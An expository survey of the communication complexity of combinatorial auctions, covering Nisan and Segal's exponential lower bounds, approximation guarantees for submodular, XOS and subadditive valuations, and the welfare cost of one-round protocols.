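With two bidders, there is a tied state for every valuation that bidder 1 could have, so an efficient protocol needs at least as many messages as there are valuations. When values are real numbers, the bidders must communicate at least 2^L − 1 real numbers, as many as bidder 1's full report contains. Packing several values into one number does not reduce this number. Nisan and Segal show that if two tied states have messages with nearly the same meaning, their valuations are nearly the same too, so the message space needs as many dimensions as the space of valuations.

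For two bidders the bound is exact, because one bidder can report everything and the other can then name the best allocation. The same lower bound holds with more bidders, since the additional bidders may want nothing. With more bidders, (N − 1)(2^L − 1) numbers are always enough, because every bidder but one can make a full report. Nisan and Segal left the exact requirement for more than two bidders as an open problem. They credit Moshe Babaioff with observing that this upper limit is too high when bidders greatly outnumber items. At most L bidders can receive anything, so no bundle should go to a bidder outside the L who value it most, and L(2^L − 1) numbers are enough to verify efficiency.

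The communication burden is exponential in the number of items, but only roughly proportional to the number of bundles. The result behind the bound is stated in terms of alternatives, not items. If two people must choose among twenty alternatives, and each may value them in any way, they need to communicate nineteen numbers, one fewer than the number of alternatives because only differences in value matter.

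### Guaranteeing more than half

Selling all the items as one lot to the higher of two bidders guarantees at least half the maximum total value. To find how much communication a better guarantee requires, Nisan and Segal consider bidders who value every bundle at 0 or 1. Bundles with fewer than half the items are worth 0, those with more than half are worth 1, and each half-size bundle can be worth either, independently of the others. Four items form six half-size bundles, so there are 2^6 = 64 such valuations.

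The dual of each of these valuations belongs to the same family. With four items, if bidder 2 has the dual of bidder 1's valuation, bidder 2 values a pair exactly when bidder 1 does not value the remaining pair, so every allocation totals 1. Suppose two valuations, v and w, differ on the pair ab, which is worth 1 under v and 0 under w. If bidder 1 has v and bidder 2 has the dual of w, giving ab to bidder 1 and cd to bidder 2 totals 2. A procedure that guarantees more than half the maximum total value must reach 2 in this state. But any allocation that does so totals 0 when bidder 1 has w and bidder 2 has the dual of v, although giving everything to bidder 1 would total 1. No single allocation meets the guarantee in both of these states, so the 64 tied states need 64 different messages, or 6 bits.

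In general, guaranteeing a share above 1/2 takes at least one bit for every half-size bundle. There are C(L, L/2) ways to choose half the items, or about √(2/(πL)) × 2^L when L is large. The last column of the table uses Nisan and Segal's typist, who makes 200 keystrokes a minute of 8 bits each.

| Items | Numbers needed for exact efficiency | Bits needed for a share above 1/2 | Time to type those bits |
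| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,023 | 252 | 9 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 184,756 | just under 2 hours |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 155,117,520 | 67 days |
| 40 | 1,099,511,627,775 | 137,846,528,820 | 164 years |

Nisan and Segal's figures of 16 gigabytes and 164 years are right if a gigabyte is 2^30 bytes and the typist never takes a break. The 164 years is based on eight bits per keystroke, but a choice among 26 letters conveys at most 4.7 bits, and at that rate the typing would take about 280 years. For 20 items, the bound is no obstacle. It becomes prohibitive somewhere between 20 and 40 items, where each additional item nearly doubles it.

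Once the seller requires more than half of the maximum total value, getting close to all of it takes comparatively little extra communication. For 40 items, one bidder's full report at ten bits per value is about 80 times as long as the minimum for any share above 1/2, and it brings the seller within about a thousandth of the maximum.

### Many bidders and the 1/N barrier

With N bidders, Nisan and Segal prove that any guaranteed share above the 1/N from selling one lot requires at least

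ln 2 × exp(L/(2N²) − 2 ln N) bits.

The dual valuation links only two bidders, so it doesn't help here. The proof instead encodes another communication problem, already known to be hard, as an auction. Roughgarden gives a particularly clear version.

In the hard problem, each bidder has a private list of numbers between 1 and t. Either some number appears on every list or no two lists share a number, and the bidders must find out which. There are (N + 1)^t states in which no two lists share a number, because each number can be on one of the N lists or on none. If a message proves that the bidders are in such a state, then for each number there must be a bidder who doesn't have it on her list in any state where the bidders accept the message. Otherwise, we could combine lists from different accepted states, choosing for each bidder a list that contains the number, and the bidders would accept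 the message even though the number was on every list. That leaves N possibilities for each number, so one message can cover at most N^t states. Covering all (N + 1)^t states therefore takes at least (1 + 1/N)^t messages, and so at least t/N bits.

In the auction version of this problem, each number stands for a way of dividing the items into N parts, one for each bidder. A bidder's value is 1 if she gets all the items in her part of some division on her list, and 0 otherwise. Any two parts from different divisions must share an item. With four items and two bidders, three divisions work: ab and cd, ac and bd, and ad and bc, where the first pair in each is intended for bidder 1.

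Suppose bidder 1 has the first two divisions on her list and bidder 2 has the last two. They have the second in common, so the seller can satisfy both by giving ac to her and bd to him. If bidder 2 instead has only the third, he needs bc, while she needs ab or ac. Both of her bundles overlap with his, so the seller can satisfy only one bidder. The problem of fitting in as many non-overlapping bundles as possible is called *set packing*.

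With N bidders, the maximum welfare is N if all the lists have a division in common and 1 if no two lists do. A procedure that guarantees more than 1/N of the maximum must find an allocation worth more than 1 when all the lists share a division. The bidders can then tell which case they are in by adding up their values for that allocation, which takes one extra bit per bidder. This solves the hard problem, so the procedure cannot use much less communication than that problem requires.

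The number of suitable divisions, t, determines the size of the bound. If each division independently assigns every item to a bidder at random, two given parts from different divisions share no item with probability (1 − 1/N²)^L, which is less than e^(−L/N²). There are fewer than N²t² such pairs of parts. If t is about e^(L/(2N²))/N, there is a positive chance that every pair overlaps, so a suitable set of divisions exists. Dividing t by N then gives the formula, up to the constant ln 2.

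At realistic sizes, this bound is far weaker than the one for two bidders. With 40 items and two bidders, the formula gives about 26 bits, compared with 138 billion from the dual valuations. With 40 items and three bidders, it gives less than one bit. For the bound to reach a billion bits, three bidders would need about 420 items and ten bidders more than 5,100. Guaranteeing a share above 1/2 with three bidders and 40 items still requires 138 billion bits, since the third bidder may want nothing, but these bounds leave open how much communication a share between 1/3 and 1/2 requires. *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2017) states that the barrier is exponential only when the number of items grows faster than the square of the number of bidders.

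### A greedy procedure for many bidders

When there are many bidders, a greedy procedure that requires little communication can do better than selling all the items as one lot. In each round, every bidder who has not yet won names the bundle of unsold items with the highest ratio of her value to the square root of the bundle's size, and states the ratio. The bidder with the highest ratio gets her bundle and leaves. The N bidders announce at most N(N + 1)/2 bundles in total, each with its ratio.

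The square root is a compromise between ranking bids by value and ranking them by value per item, either of which could leave the seller with little more than 1/L of the maximum. If he ranked them by value, a bidder offering 1.01 for all L items would beat L bidders who each offered 1 for a different item. If he ranked them by value per item, a bid of 1.01 for one item would beat a bid of L for all L items.

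*Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* proves that the greedy rule secures at least 1/√L of the maximum total value when each bidder wants one particular bundle. Nisan and Segal state the same guarantee for general valuations, but the share can be somewhat lower in that case. Suppose bidder 1 values a at 1.01, b at 1 and the pair at 1.01, while bidder 2 wants only a, which he values at 1. Bidder 1 wins a and leaves the auction, for a total of 1.01. Giving her b and him a would have yielded 2, so the greedy share is about 0.505, below the stated 1/√2, or about 0.707. A bidder can miss the bundle she would get in the optimal allocation because someone else has taken part of it or because she has already won something else. Accounting for both gives a guaranteed share of 1/√(2L).

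With 100 items, that share is about 1/14. With five bidders, selling all the items as one lot is better because it guarantees 1/5. With fifty bidders, one lot guarantees only 1/50, so the greedy procedure is better, and it takes at most 1,275 announcements. Both shares shrink towards zero as the numbers of bidders and items grow together. Nisan (2002), in *The communication complexity of approximate set packing and covering*, found that hardly any improvement is possible for set packing with polynomial communication.

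A short message can also take a lot of work to prepare. To name her best ratio, a bidder may have to compare every bundle still available. *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I* (Blumrosen and Nisan, 2005) shows that an auctioneer who only asks bidders what they would buy at stated prices can match the best share of the optimal welfare generally possible with polynomial communication. To answer, a bidder must again find her favourite among all the bundles at those prices.

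### Valuations with no pattern

The bound for two bidders depends on valuations that few real bidders could have. With 40 items, there are 138 billion half-size bundles, and knowing the values of all but one of them reveals nothing about the last. Swapping one item for another in a bundle of 20 can change its value from zero to the maximum. A telecom company that bases its valuation on a business plan would not have values like these, because the same forecasts of customers and costs affect many bundles.

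The seller's prior knowledge matters because it reduces the number of possible valuations. If the dual of every possible valuation is also possible, two bidders must communicate at least as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of that number. They never need many more, because bidder 1 can send her valuation's position in a list of the possible valuations, and bidder 2 can then name the allocation. If the seller knew that each bidder had one of a million valuations, twenty bits plus the name of an allocation would be enough, however many items were for sale.

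A restriction that sounds severe can still leave far too many possibilities. *The Communication Complexity of Efficient Allocation Problems* (Nisan and Segal, 2002), an earlier draft, considers a bidder who is known to want no more than six of thirty items. Her full report would still contain more than half a million numbers. The argument fails, however, if the restriction excludes the duals. For example, if both bidders are known to regard the items as substitutes, a valuation paired with its dual is not a permitted state unless each bundle is worth the sum of its items' values. Another argument may still give an exponential bound, depending on the exact restriction.

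### Good results on average

A seller who runs many auctions might accept an occasional long exchange with bidders, and an occasional bad result if the average were good. Nisan and Segal prove two theorems for this case, measuring both welfare and communication as averages over a probability distribution of valuations.

For any number of bidders N and every L, there is a joint distribution of valuations for which achieving an expected share even slightly above 1/N requires at least c × exp(L/(2N²) − 5 ln N) bits on average, where c is a fixed constant. The proof starts from the fact that the problem of the lists requires many bits even for protocols that flip coins and may sometimes be wrong. By the minimax theorem of game theory, there must then be a distribution of lists on which every protocol that uses few bits and no coin flips is often wrong. In the auction, the bidders' valuations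 under this distribution may be correlated. Roughgarden cites later work with a stronger bound for protocols that flip coins, which would replace the 5 in the formula with a 2.

The other theorem covers two bidders with independent valuations. Each bidder draws a random collection of half-size bundles. Bidder 1 values each bundle in her collection at 1, and bidder 2 does the same for each bundle whose complement is in his. Both value larger bundles at 1 and smaller ones at 0. The maximum total value is 2 if the two collections share a bundle and 1 otherwise. Babai, Frankl and Simon showed in 1986 that, for a suitable distribution, bidders will be wrong at least 1% of the time about whether the collections overlap if they exchange fewer bits than a constant times the square root of the number of half-size bundles. A wrong allocation loses at least half the available welfare, so a procedure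 that achieves 99.5% of the maximum on average can be wrong at most 1% of the time. The number of bits it needs therefore grows exponentially with L.

This second theorem is much weaker than the worst-case bound. For 40 items the square root is about 371,000, and the constant is unknown. The theorem also leaves open whether a seller could achieve, for example, 90% of the maximum with little communication. Nisan and Segal say they did not try to improve the 99.5% figure, and they expect that a much stronger result is possible.

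Neither theorem is evidence about actual bidders. Nisan and Segal write of the distributions that "we do not claim to be realistic", and the proofs require only that some bad distribution exists. The theorems rule out a procedure that uses little communication and does better on average than selling the items as one lot under every distribution. The 2002 draft likewise concludes that such procedures can work well only for a restricted class of distributions.

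### Leaving the work to the bidders

Roughgarden's *Barbados Lectures* show that a seller cannot avoid the barrier by selling each item separately and leaving the bidders to work out how to combine them. The argument uses equilibria, in which no bidder can gain by changing only her own strategy. Each bidder can check this condition from her own valuation and the announced strategies, just as she would check an oracle's message. An approximate equilibrium with a short description always exists, as long as the number of strategies is not astronomically large.

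Suppose every approximate equilibrium of a simple auction achieved more than 1/N of the maximum welfare. An oracle could then prove briefly that no allocation yields more than N times the equilibrium's expected welfare, by announcing the equilibrium and that welfare. The set-packing argument shows that some states have no short proof of this kind. So when there are many more items than the square of the number of bidders, no simple auction can guarantee more than 1/N of the maximum welfare at every approximate equilibrium.

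### The comparison with Arrow's theorem

Nisan and Segal argue that combinatorial auctions can be useful even if no practical auction can guarantee more than a trivial share of the maximum welfare. They compare their result to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. Researchers responded to Arrow's theorem by looking for restrictions on preferences under which particular methods work well, rather than dismissing elections and committees as useless. Nisan and Segal hope that auction designers will do the same.

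The reply is fair, because both theorems concern guarantees that must hold for every possible set of preferences. An auction of 40 licences can find an excellent allocation in each of a hundred sales without contradicting the bound, as long as none of the sales involves one of the hard combinations of valuations. But Nisan and Segal argue that anyone who proposes an auction should have to identify the settings in which it works well. Good simulation results are not enough for this unless the designer can also explain why real bidders would resemble the simulated ones.

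## Which kinds of valuation need less communication

A seller can avoid the exponential bound only if it knows beforehand that the bidders' valuations belong to a restricted class. Economists and computer scientists have studied a nested sequence of such classes, which differ in how much one item can raise the value of another.

### From additive to general valuations

A valuation is *additive* if every bundle is worth the sum of its items' separate values. A dealer who can resell three paintings for 3, 2 and 1 values the first two at 5 and all three at 6.

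A bidder has a *gross substitutes* valuation if a rise in the price of some items never makes her drop an item whose price has stayed the same. For example, a bidder may need one flat and value three flats at 5, 4 and 3, so any set of flats is worth as much to her as the best one in it. If the price of her chosen flat rises, she may switch to another, but she never drops a flat because a different one costs more. Economists use "substitutes" in this stricter sense.

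A valuation is *submodular* if an item never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one inside it. Suppose a factory can burn up to 40 tonnes of fuel, each tonne is worth 1 to its owner, and a seller offers two lots of 20 tonnes and one of 30. The owner's valuation is submodular because a lot never adds more value when she already has more fuel, but it does not satisfy gross substitutes. At prices of 12 for each small lot and 15 for the large one, she does best by buying the two small lots, gaining 40 − 24 = 16. If the price of the first small lot rises to 16, she does best by buying only the large lot, gaining 30 − 15 = 15. She drops the second small lot even though its price has not changed.

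An *XOS* valuation is the maximum of several additive ones. For example, a company might choose between two business plans after the auction. The first uses items a and b, which contribute 2 each, and the second uses only c, which contributes 3. If the company holds only c, adding b gains it nothing. If it holds a and c, adding b lets it switch plans and raises its value from 3 to 4. Item b adds more to the larger bundle, so the valuation is not submodular. *Toward Constant-Factor Maximin Share Guarantees for Subadditive Valuations* (2026) gives an equivalent definition, in which every bundle has item prices that add up to its value, and the prices of the items in any smaller bundle inside it add up to no more than that smaller bundle's value. In the example, the prices for the bundle of all three items are 2 for a, 2 for b and 0 for c.

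A valuation is *subadditive* if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. Suppose a bidder values any one or two of three items at 1, and all three at 2. This valuation is subadditive but not XOS. To be XOS, it would need item prices that add up to 2, with no two adding up to more than 1, but three such prices can total at most 1.5.

General valuations also allow complements, as in the licence example, where bidder 1 values each licence at 4 and the pair at 12. With two items, the gross substitutes, submodular, XOS and subadditive classes are identical, because each requires only that the pair be worth no more than the sum of the items' separate values. With more items, each class in that list strictly contains the one before it.

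Two other kinds of valuation are defined independently of this chain. When the items are identical, a bidder cares only about how many she gets. A *succinct* valuation can be stated in full with few bits. For example, a *single-minded* bidder wants one particular bundle and places no value on a bundle missing any of its items.

The table gives the results for each class. "Polynomial" communication means the number of bits grows no faster than some fixed power of the numbers of items and bidders. The shares listed for the submodular, XOS and subadditive classes hold for any number of bidders.

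| Class | Numbers needed for exact efficiency | Guaranteed share with polynomial communication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | L | as close to 1 as the seller likes |
| Gross substitutes | L | as close to 1 as the seller likes |
| Submodular | at least C(L, L/2) − 1 | just above 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632; the limit is at most 0.816 |
| XOS | at least C(L, L/2) − 1 | 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 |
| Subadditive | at least C(L, L/2) − 1 | 1/2 |
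| General | at least 2^L − 1 | 1/N with few bidders, about 1/√L with many |
| Identical items | L | as close to 1 as the seller likes, with about log L bits |
| Succinct | a full report, which is short | 1 |

### Item prices for gross substitutes

When bidder 1 values the pair at 12, no prices for the single licences can support the efficient allocation between her and bidder 2, who values Easton at 7, Weston at 6 and the pair at 9. If her value for the pair falls to 7, the licences are substitutes for her too. The efficient allocation then gives her Weston and him Easton, for a total value of 11, and prices of 3 for Easton and 2 for Weston support it. At these prices, she would gain 2 from Weston, 1 from Easton or 2 from the pair, and he would gain 4 from any of the three bundles.

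Such prices exist for any number of items when every bidder has a gross substitutes valuation, and a rising auction comes close to them. Every item starts at a price of zero, and a bidder can take an item from its current holder by offering a small step more. Because valuations are gross substitutes, the bidder who loses the item still wants her other items, whose prices have not changed. When the bidding stops, every bidder holds a bundle she would choose at roughly the current prices, and any item without a holder still has a price of zero. The L prices support the allocation up to an error that depends on the step size, so the allocation is close to efficient by the easy half of Proposition 1.

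Bidders must communicate at least L numbers, even when valuations are additive. An additive valuation is its own dual, so each list of L item values gives a different tied state that needs its own message.

The rising auction is slow when the seller wants high accuracy, because a price step one tenth the size can mean ten times as many rounds. In a faster search described by Nisan and Segal, the seller proposes a price for each item and a target gain for each bidder, and any bidder who could gain more than her target names a bundle that would give her more. Each such answer rules out some of the remaining combinations of prices and targets. The seller chooses the proposals using the ellipsoid method, a standard method from linear programming. The number of rounds then grows with the logarithm of the accuracy, so each further decimal place adds about as many rounds as the last.

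### Exact efficiency with submodular valuations

The exponential bound applies again when the class is widened from gross substitutes to submodular valuations. The dual of a submodular valuation is generally not submodular, so Nisan and Segal instead proved the bound with a family of valuations that differ only in the values of half-size bundles.

In the four-item version of the construction, each item alone is worth 0.5, each pair is worth between 0.75 and 1, and any three or four items are worth 1. The first item adds 0.5, the second adds between 0.25 and 0.5, the third adds at most 0.25, and the fourth adds nothing. The amount added never increases, so the valuation is submodular whatever values the six pairs take within that range.

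If bidder 2 values each pair at 1.75 minus bidder 1's value for the other two items, every split into two pairs yields 1.75, while any other allocation yields at most 1.5. The six even splits tie, just as all full allocations did with ordinary duals, and different valuations again need different messages. Only five of the six pair values can be chosen freely, because the construction requires the values of one pair and its complement to add up to 1.75 for each bidder. This ensures that an even split remains efficient when valuations from two different tied states are combined.

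For L items, the same construction requires C(L, L/2) − 1 numbers. With 40 items, that is one eighth of a full report on a general valuation. The bound also applies to XOS and subadditive valuations, because both classes include all submodular valuations.

Nisan and Segal show that near-perfect efficiency also requires exponential communication. With L items, guaranteeing a share above 1 − 1/(2L) of the maximum total value, or 98.75% for 40 items, takes at least C(L, L/2) − 1 bits. They could not determine whether polynomial communication might guarantee any fixed share below 1, such as 95%, regardless of the number of items.

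### Identical items

Suppose two bidders compete for 1,000 identical permits. If nothing is known about how their values rise with the number of permits, they must communicate 1,000 numbers to find an exactly efficient allocation. The dual of a valuation that depends only on the number of items also depends only on that number, so the argument for general valuations applies unchanged.

A good approximation requires far less communication than exact efficiency. Suppose bidder 1 values all the permits at 100 and rounds each of her values down to a whole number. Her rounded value can jump at most 100 times as the number of permits grows, so she only needs to list the quantities at which it jumps. Each quantity takes about 10 bits, for a total of 1,000 bits. Bidder 2 then adds his own exact values and names the best split. Rounding reduces total welfare by less than 1, and the maximum is at least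 100, so the loss is under 1%. With a million permits, each quantity takes 20 bits, so the message only doubles in length, while exact efficiency would require a million numbers.

The saving in communication disappears if the seller requires the error to shrink as the number of items grows. By Nisan and Segal's bound, guaranteeing more than a 1 − 1/(4L) share of the maximum total value for L permits takes at least L − 1 bits, or about a million bits for a million permits. The shape of the valuations also matters, because a single price per permit supports an efficient allocation if each additional permit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before.

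### How the shares of 1 − 1/e and 1/2 arise

Feige and Vondrák (2010) review the method behind the share of 1 − 1/e in *The Submodular Welfare Problem with Demand Queries*. The method begins with a *fractional* allocation, in which a bidder may receive, say, half of one bundle and half of another. Each bidder's fractions may add up to at most one, and the bidders together may use at most one of each item. The best fractional allocation is worth at least as much as the best allocation of whole bundles, and the seller can find it with polynomial communication by asking bidders what they would buy at various item prices.

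Each bidder then draws one bundle at random, with her fractions as the probabilities. If several bidders draw the same item, a lottery decides who keeps it. In the hardest case for this method, each of N bidders draws a given item with probability 1/N. The chance that at least one of them draws it is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N. With a fair lottery, each bidder who draws the item keeps it with this same probability, which is 3/4 for two bidders and about 0.70 for three, and falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, as N grows.

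The supporting prices of an XOS valuation add up to the bundle's value, and any part of the bundle is worth at least the sum of its items' prices. A bidder who keeps each item of her bundle with probability 0.632 therefore keeps, on average, at least a 0.632 share of the bundle's value. *Complement-Free Couples Must Communicate* (2018) reports that no protocol with polynomial communication can guarantee XOS bidders a larger share than 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N.

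Subadditive valuations don't always have such prices. In the example where any one or two items are worth 1 and all three are worth 2, suppose the lottery always takes away exactly one item, chosen uniformly at random. The bidder keeps each item with probability 2/3 but always loses half her value. Uriel Feige found a different way to resolve the conflicts, which guarantees a 1/2 approximation for subadditive bidders.

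Roughgarden gives a short argument that, with many bidders, little more than half the maximum welfare can be guaranteed without exponential communication. The argument uses the set-packing valuations behind the 1/N barrier, with 1 added to the value of every non-empty bundle. Every non-empty bundle is then worth 1 or 2, so no bundle can be worth more than two others combined, and the valuation is subadditive. The maximum welfare is 2N if all the lists share a division and at most N + 1 if no two lists do. A protocol that guaranteed a share above (N + 1)/(2N) could tell the two cases apart, which takes exponential communication when the number of items is much larger than the square of the number of bidders. For ten bidders, the limit is 0.55.

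For two bidders, the same argument gives an upper bound of only 3/4. *Complement-Free Couples Must Communicate* lowered this to 1/2 by proving that two subadditive bidders cannot secure more without exponential communication. Selling everything as one lot to the higher bidder already secures 1/2, so knowing that two bidders are subadditive does not improve the guarantee.

The guarantee of 1/2 does not shrink as the number of bidders grows, so the gain is large when there are many. The bidders can find a good allocation without anyone learning an accurate summary of what each of them wants. Such a summary could not be short, because according to *Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction* (2017), any encoding of subadditive valuations in polynomially many bits must lose precision by a factor of order √L.

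### The open gap for submodular bidders

When valuations are submodular, a simple procedure achieves at least half the maximum welfare. The seller offers the items one at a time and gives each to the bidder who reports the highest added value for it, given what she already has. This requires one number per bidder per item, or NL numbers in total. Submodular valuations are also XOS, so the method with fractional allocations applies and raises the guaranteed share to 1 − 1/e.

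Feige and Vondrák proved that submodular valuations allow a better guarantee than 1 − 1/e, which is a natural barrier for XOS valuations. In the worst cases for the older method, each item has a chance of about 1/e that no bidder draws it, which leaves room for improvement. Their procedure lets each bidder draw two bundles and combine items from both. They proved an improvement of about 10⁻¹², and Vondrák obtained 10⁻⁵ with a longer proof. Both gains are too small to matter to a seller.

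Dobzinski and Vondrák (2012), in *On the Hardness of Welfare Maximization in Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations*, proved a limit on how well welfare can be approximated with little communication when valuations are submodular. They start from a valuation that depends only on the number of items in a bundle and grows more slowly as the bundle gets larger. They then choose an exponentially large family of bundles, any two of which share few items, and create a peak around each one by raising the value of every bundle close to it. No bundle is close to two members of the family, so each peak can be included or left out independently, and the valuation stays submodular. Each bidder knows only her own peaks. Deciding whether an allocation can give every bidder a bundle from one of her peaks is as hard as deciding whether the bidders' private lists share an entry.

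As a result, no polynomial protocol can guarantee submodular bidders more than 1 − 1/(2e), or about 0.816. For two bidders the limit is 17/18, or about 0.944. This settled a question Nisan and Segal had left open, by showing that a fixed share such as 95% cannot be guaranteed in general. The best guarantee is still known only to lie between 0.632 and 0.816. *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, December 2025) gives the same interval.

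### Adding bidders who can state everything

If every bidder has a succinct valuation, they can all report in full, and the only remaining difficulty is computing the allocation. Dobzinski and Vondrák show that even when each bidder has a submodular valuation and cares about only a fixed number of items, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 0.816 of the maximum welfare unless P = NP.

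Succinct bidders can report their valuations with little communication, but adding enough of them to an auction lowers the guaranteed share. Qiu and colleagues prove that the share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when the other bidders are subadditive, and from 1 − 1/e to 1/2 when the others are XOS.

The construction for XOS bidders arranges the items in a grid, for example 24 items in four rows and six columns. Each of six single-minded bidders wants a different whole column. Each of four XOS bidders wants items from a different row and has a private list of pairs of columns. Suppose a column bidder values a complete column at 2, while a row bidder values her items in both columns of a listed pair at 3, and one such item at 1.5. Items from different listed pairs do not add up, because she gets the value of only the best pair. The seller can then obtain 12 by serving either all the column bidders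 or all the row bidders.

Suppose that columns 5 and 6 form a pair on every row bidder's list. The seller can give those two columns to the row bidders, for a value of 12, and the other four to the column bidders, for a value of 8, which makes a total of 20. But to do this he has to find the common pair. If he gives the row bidders pairs that differ from row to row, he removes single items from many columns, and a column missing an item is worth nothing to its bidder. If the row bidders' pairs together include columns 1 to 4, for example, only two column bidders can still be served, and the total is 16.

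The full construction has many more rows and columns, the lists are exponentially long, and each listed set covers only a small fraction of the columns. The maximum then approaches 24. Without the common set, the row bidders' choices spread over nearly all the columns, and the seller cannot do much better than 12. The row bidders never compete with each other, because each wants items only from her own row. The problem is hard because the column bidders make it valuable for all the row bidders to choose the same columns.

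For subadditive bidders, Qiu and colleagues enlarge each column and place a hard auction among the subadditive bidders inside it. Even a seller who found the right columns could obtain only about half of the value those bidders could get from them. If the subadditive bidders can contribute up to 24 and the column bidders up to 12, the maximum approaches 36, but the seller can guarantee only about 12. The auction inside a column must stay hard for almost any small group of subadditive bidders, because otherwise the seller could avoid the difficulty by assigning only a few of them to each column.

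The limit for the subadditive case is easy to match. The seller finds the best allocation to the succinct bidders alone and an allocation to the subadditive bidders alone that achieves at least half of their maximum welfare, then chooses whichever is worth more. If the succinct bidders account for at least a third of the overall maximum welfare, the first allocation yields at least a third. Otherwise the subadditive bidders account for more than two thirds, so the second allocation yields more than a third.

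The same approach would guarantee only about 0.39 with XOS bidders. To reach 1/2, Qiu and colleagues treat all the succinct bidders as one bidder. After the random draws, a single coin toss decides whether this bidder keeps her whole bundle or none of it, which protects bidders who need every item in a set. Lotteries resolve the remaining conflicts so that each XOS bidder has at least a 1/2 chance of keeping each item she drew.

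The shares of 1/3 and 1/2 are limits for large auctions. The general bound for XOS bidders drops below 1 − 1/e only when there are more than about 7,000 of them. For smaller numbers, Qiu and colleagues separately prove slightly lower ceilings. With two XOS bidders, the ceiling falls from 0.75 to about 0.749. With three subadditive bidders, it falls from 0.5 to about 0.485, and their procedure for that case secures 3/7, or about 0.43. A few single-minded bidders cause no loss, because the seller can try every choice of which bidders to serve.

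### Knowing that a class applies

A seller can show that a bidder lies outside a class with very few questions. Bidder 1's three values in the licence example, 4, 4 and 12, rule out subadditivity and every narrower class. Confirming that a bidder belongs to a class can take far more. To establish from her answers alone that a bidder with no other known restrictions is submodular, the seller would have to compare, for every two items, what one adds with and without the other, given every possible bundle of the remaining items. Submodularity could fail at any one of those bundles, so the seller would have to check them all, which for 40 items takes about 214 trillion comparisons.

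So the evidence has to come from how bidders will use the items. The factory owner's valuation is submodular because her furnaces have a fixed capacity and one tonne of fuel is as good as another. The company with two business plans has an XOS valuation because each item contributes a fixed amount within a plan. Its valuation would not be XOS if a plan needed both a and b to work at all. Feige and Vondrák consider submodularity natural where the items do not complement each other in any way. This condition excludes mobile licences whose value depends on customers roaming between neighbouring cities. Nisan and Segal call the gross substitutes property "very restrictive", and the factory example supports this, since a limit on capacity is enough to violate the property.

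A seller who wrongly assumed that subadditive bidders had XOS valuations would lose the guarantee of 0.632, but the prices behind it would still have some meaning. Bangachev and Weinberg's *q-Partitioning Valuations* (2023) defines a series of classes between the two, which require supporting prices for groups of items instead of single items. It shows that the gap between XOS and subadditive valuations grows only logarithmically with the number of items. For any bundle of 40 items, a subadditive bidder has item prices that add up to at least 23% of the bundle's value, while the prices in any smaller bundle add up to no more than that bundle's value.

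A rising auction is riskier when the licences are complements. With bidder 1's original values, both bidders keep raising the prices until Easton costs about 6.5 and Weston about 5.5, when the pair costs as much as it is worth to bidder 1. Bidder 2 wants only one licence, say Easton, and nobody wants Weston at its current price. If the rules hold bidder 1 to her last offer, she pays 5.5 for a licence worth only 4 to her on its own. Total welfare is then 11, one less than the maximum.

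The seller can tell from the unwanted licence that something has gone wrong, but he gets no such sign when he offers items one at a time. Easton goes to bidder 2, who values it at 7, while bidder 1 values it at 4. Weston goes to bidder 1, for whom it adds 4, while for bidder 2 it adds 2. The total is again 11. The seller never asks bidder 1 about the pair, so he would hear the same answers and choose the same allocation if it were worth 100 to her instead of 12.

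If the seller knows which bidder has complements, he can handle her separately. Qiu and colleagues' procedures work just as well with one general bidder in place of the succinct ones, so they still guarantee 1/2 when the other bidders are XOS and at least 1/3 when they are subadditive. With several general bidders and enough items, the 1/N barrier applies again, with N counting only those bidders.

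## Whether later questions must depend on earlier answers

In the rising auction for gross substitutes, a bidder learns that she has lost an item before she decides what to bid on next. In a sealed-bid auction, she sends one message without knowing what anyone else wants. Computer scientists describe this difference by dividing communication into *rounds*. In each round, every bidder writes a message at the same time on a board that everyone can read. The message can depend on the bidder's own valuation and on the messages from earlier rounds. After the last round, the seller uses the board to choose an allocation. A one-round protocol is called *simultaneous*.

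One round is always enough if messages can be any length, because every bidder can report her full valuation. Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren (2013) asked in *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* how much welfare a single round loses when messages must be short. They present this as a version of Hayek's question, with central planning as the single round and the market as several rounds. They concede that a planner who posts prices and keeps revising them, as in the "market socialism" of Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, communicates just as a market does.

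### Finding the uncontested item

Suppose 10,000 bidders compete for 10,000 items. Each bidder wants only one item and has a private list of acceptable ones, each worth 1 to her. Total welfare is the number of bidders who get an acceptable item. A bidder needs 10,000 bits to report her whole list and 14 bits to name one item.

In the hard case that Dobzinski and colleagues constructed, 200 randomly chosen items are contested. Each bidder has a list of 101 acceptable items, 100 of them contested and one not, but she cannot tell which one is uncontested. The contested items can satisfy only 200 bidders, while the others can satisfy about 6,270 more.

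If every bidder names a random item from her list, only about 99 name their uncontested item. The seller can satisfy those bidders and 200 others, which is less than 5% of the maximum. In a second round, the board shows that all the contested items are taken, so each bidder without an item crosses them off her list and names the one that remains. About 6,400 bidders end up with an acceptable item, and no bidder sends more than 28 bits in total.

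No cleverer short message would make one round work. To prove this, Dobzinski and colleagues consider a message from a single bidder to a seller who already knows exactly which items are contested. Suppose a message of b bits let the seller identify the one uncontested item on her list with probability p. By relabelling the items at random and repeating the procedure about 1/p times, the two could produce a small set of candidates that almost certainly included that item, using about b/p bits. But finding the item is a version of the private-list problem behind the 1/N barrier. With N bidders and N items, it takes a number of bits proportional to √N, the approximate length of her list. So p cannot be much larger than b/√N. The seller's knowledge doesn't help, because the bidder has to write her message without it.

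With one round and very short messages, the guaranteed share therefore cannot be much better than 1/√N, and bidders can achieve about that by each naming a random acceptable item. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that without randomness the share falls to roughly 1/N. For example, if bidders always named the lowest-numbered item on their lists, and everyone's list contained item 1 and one other item, they would all name item 1.

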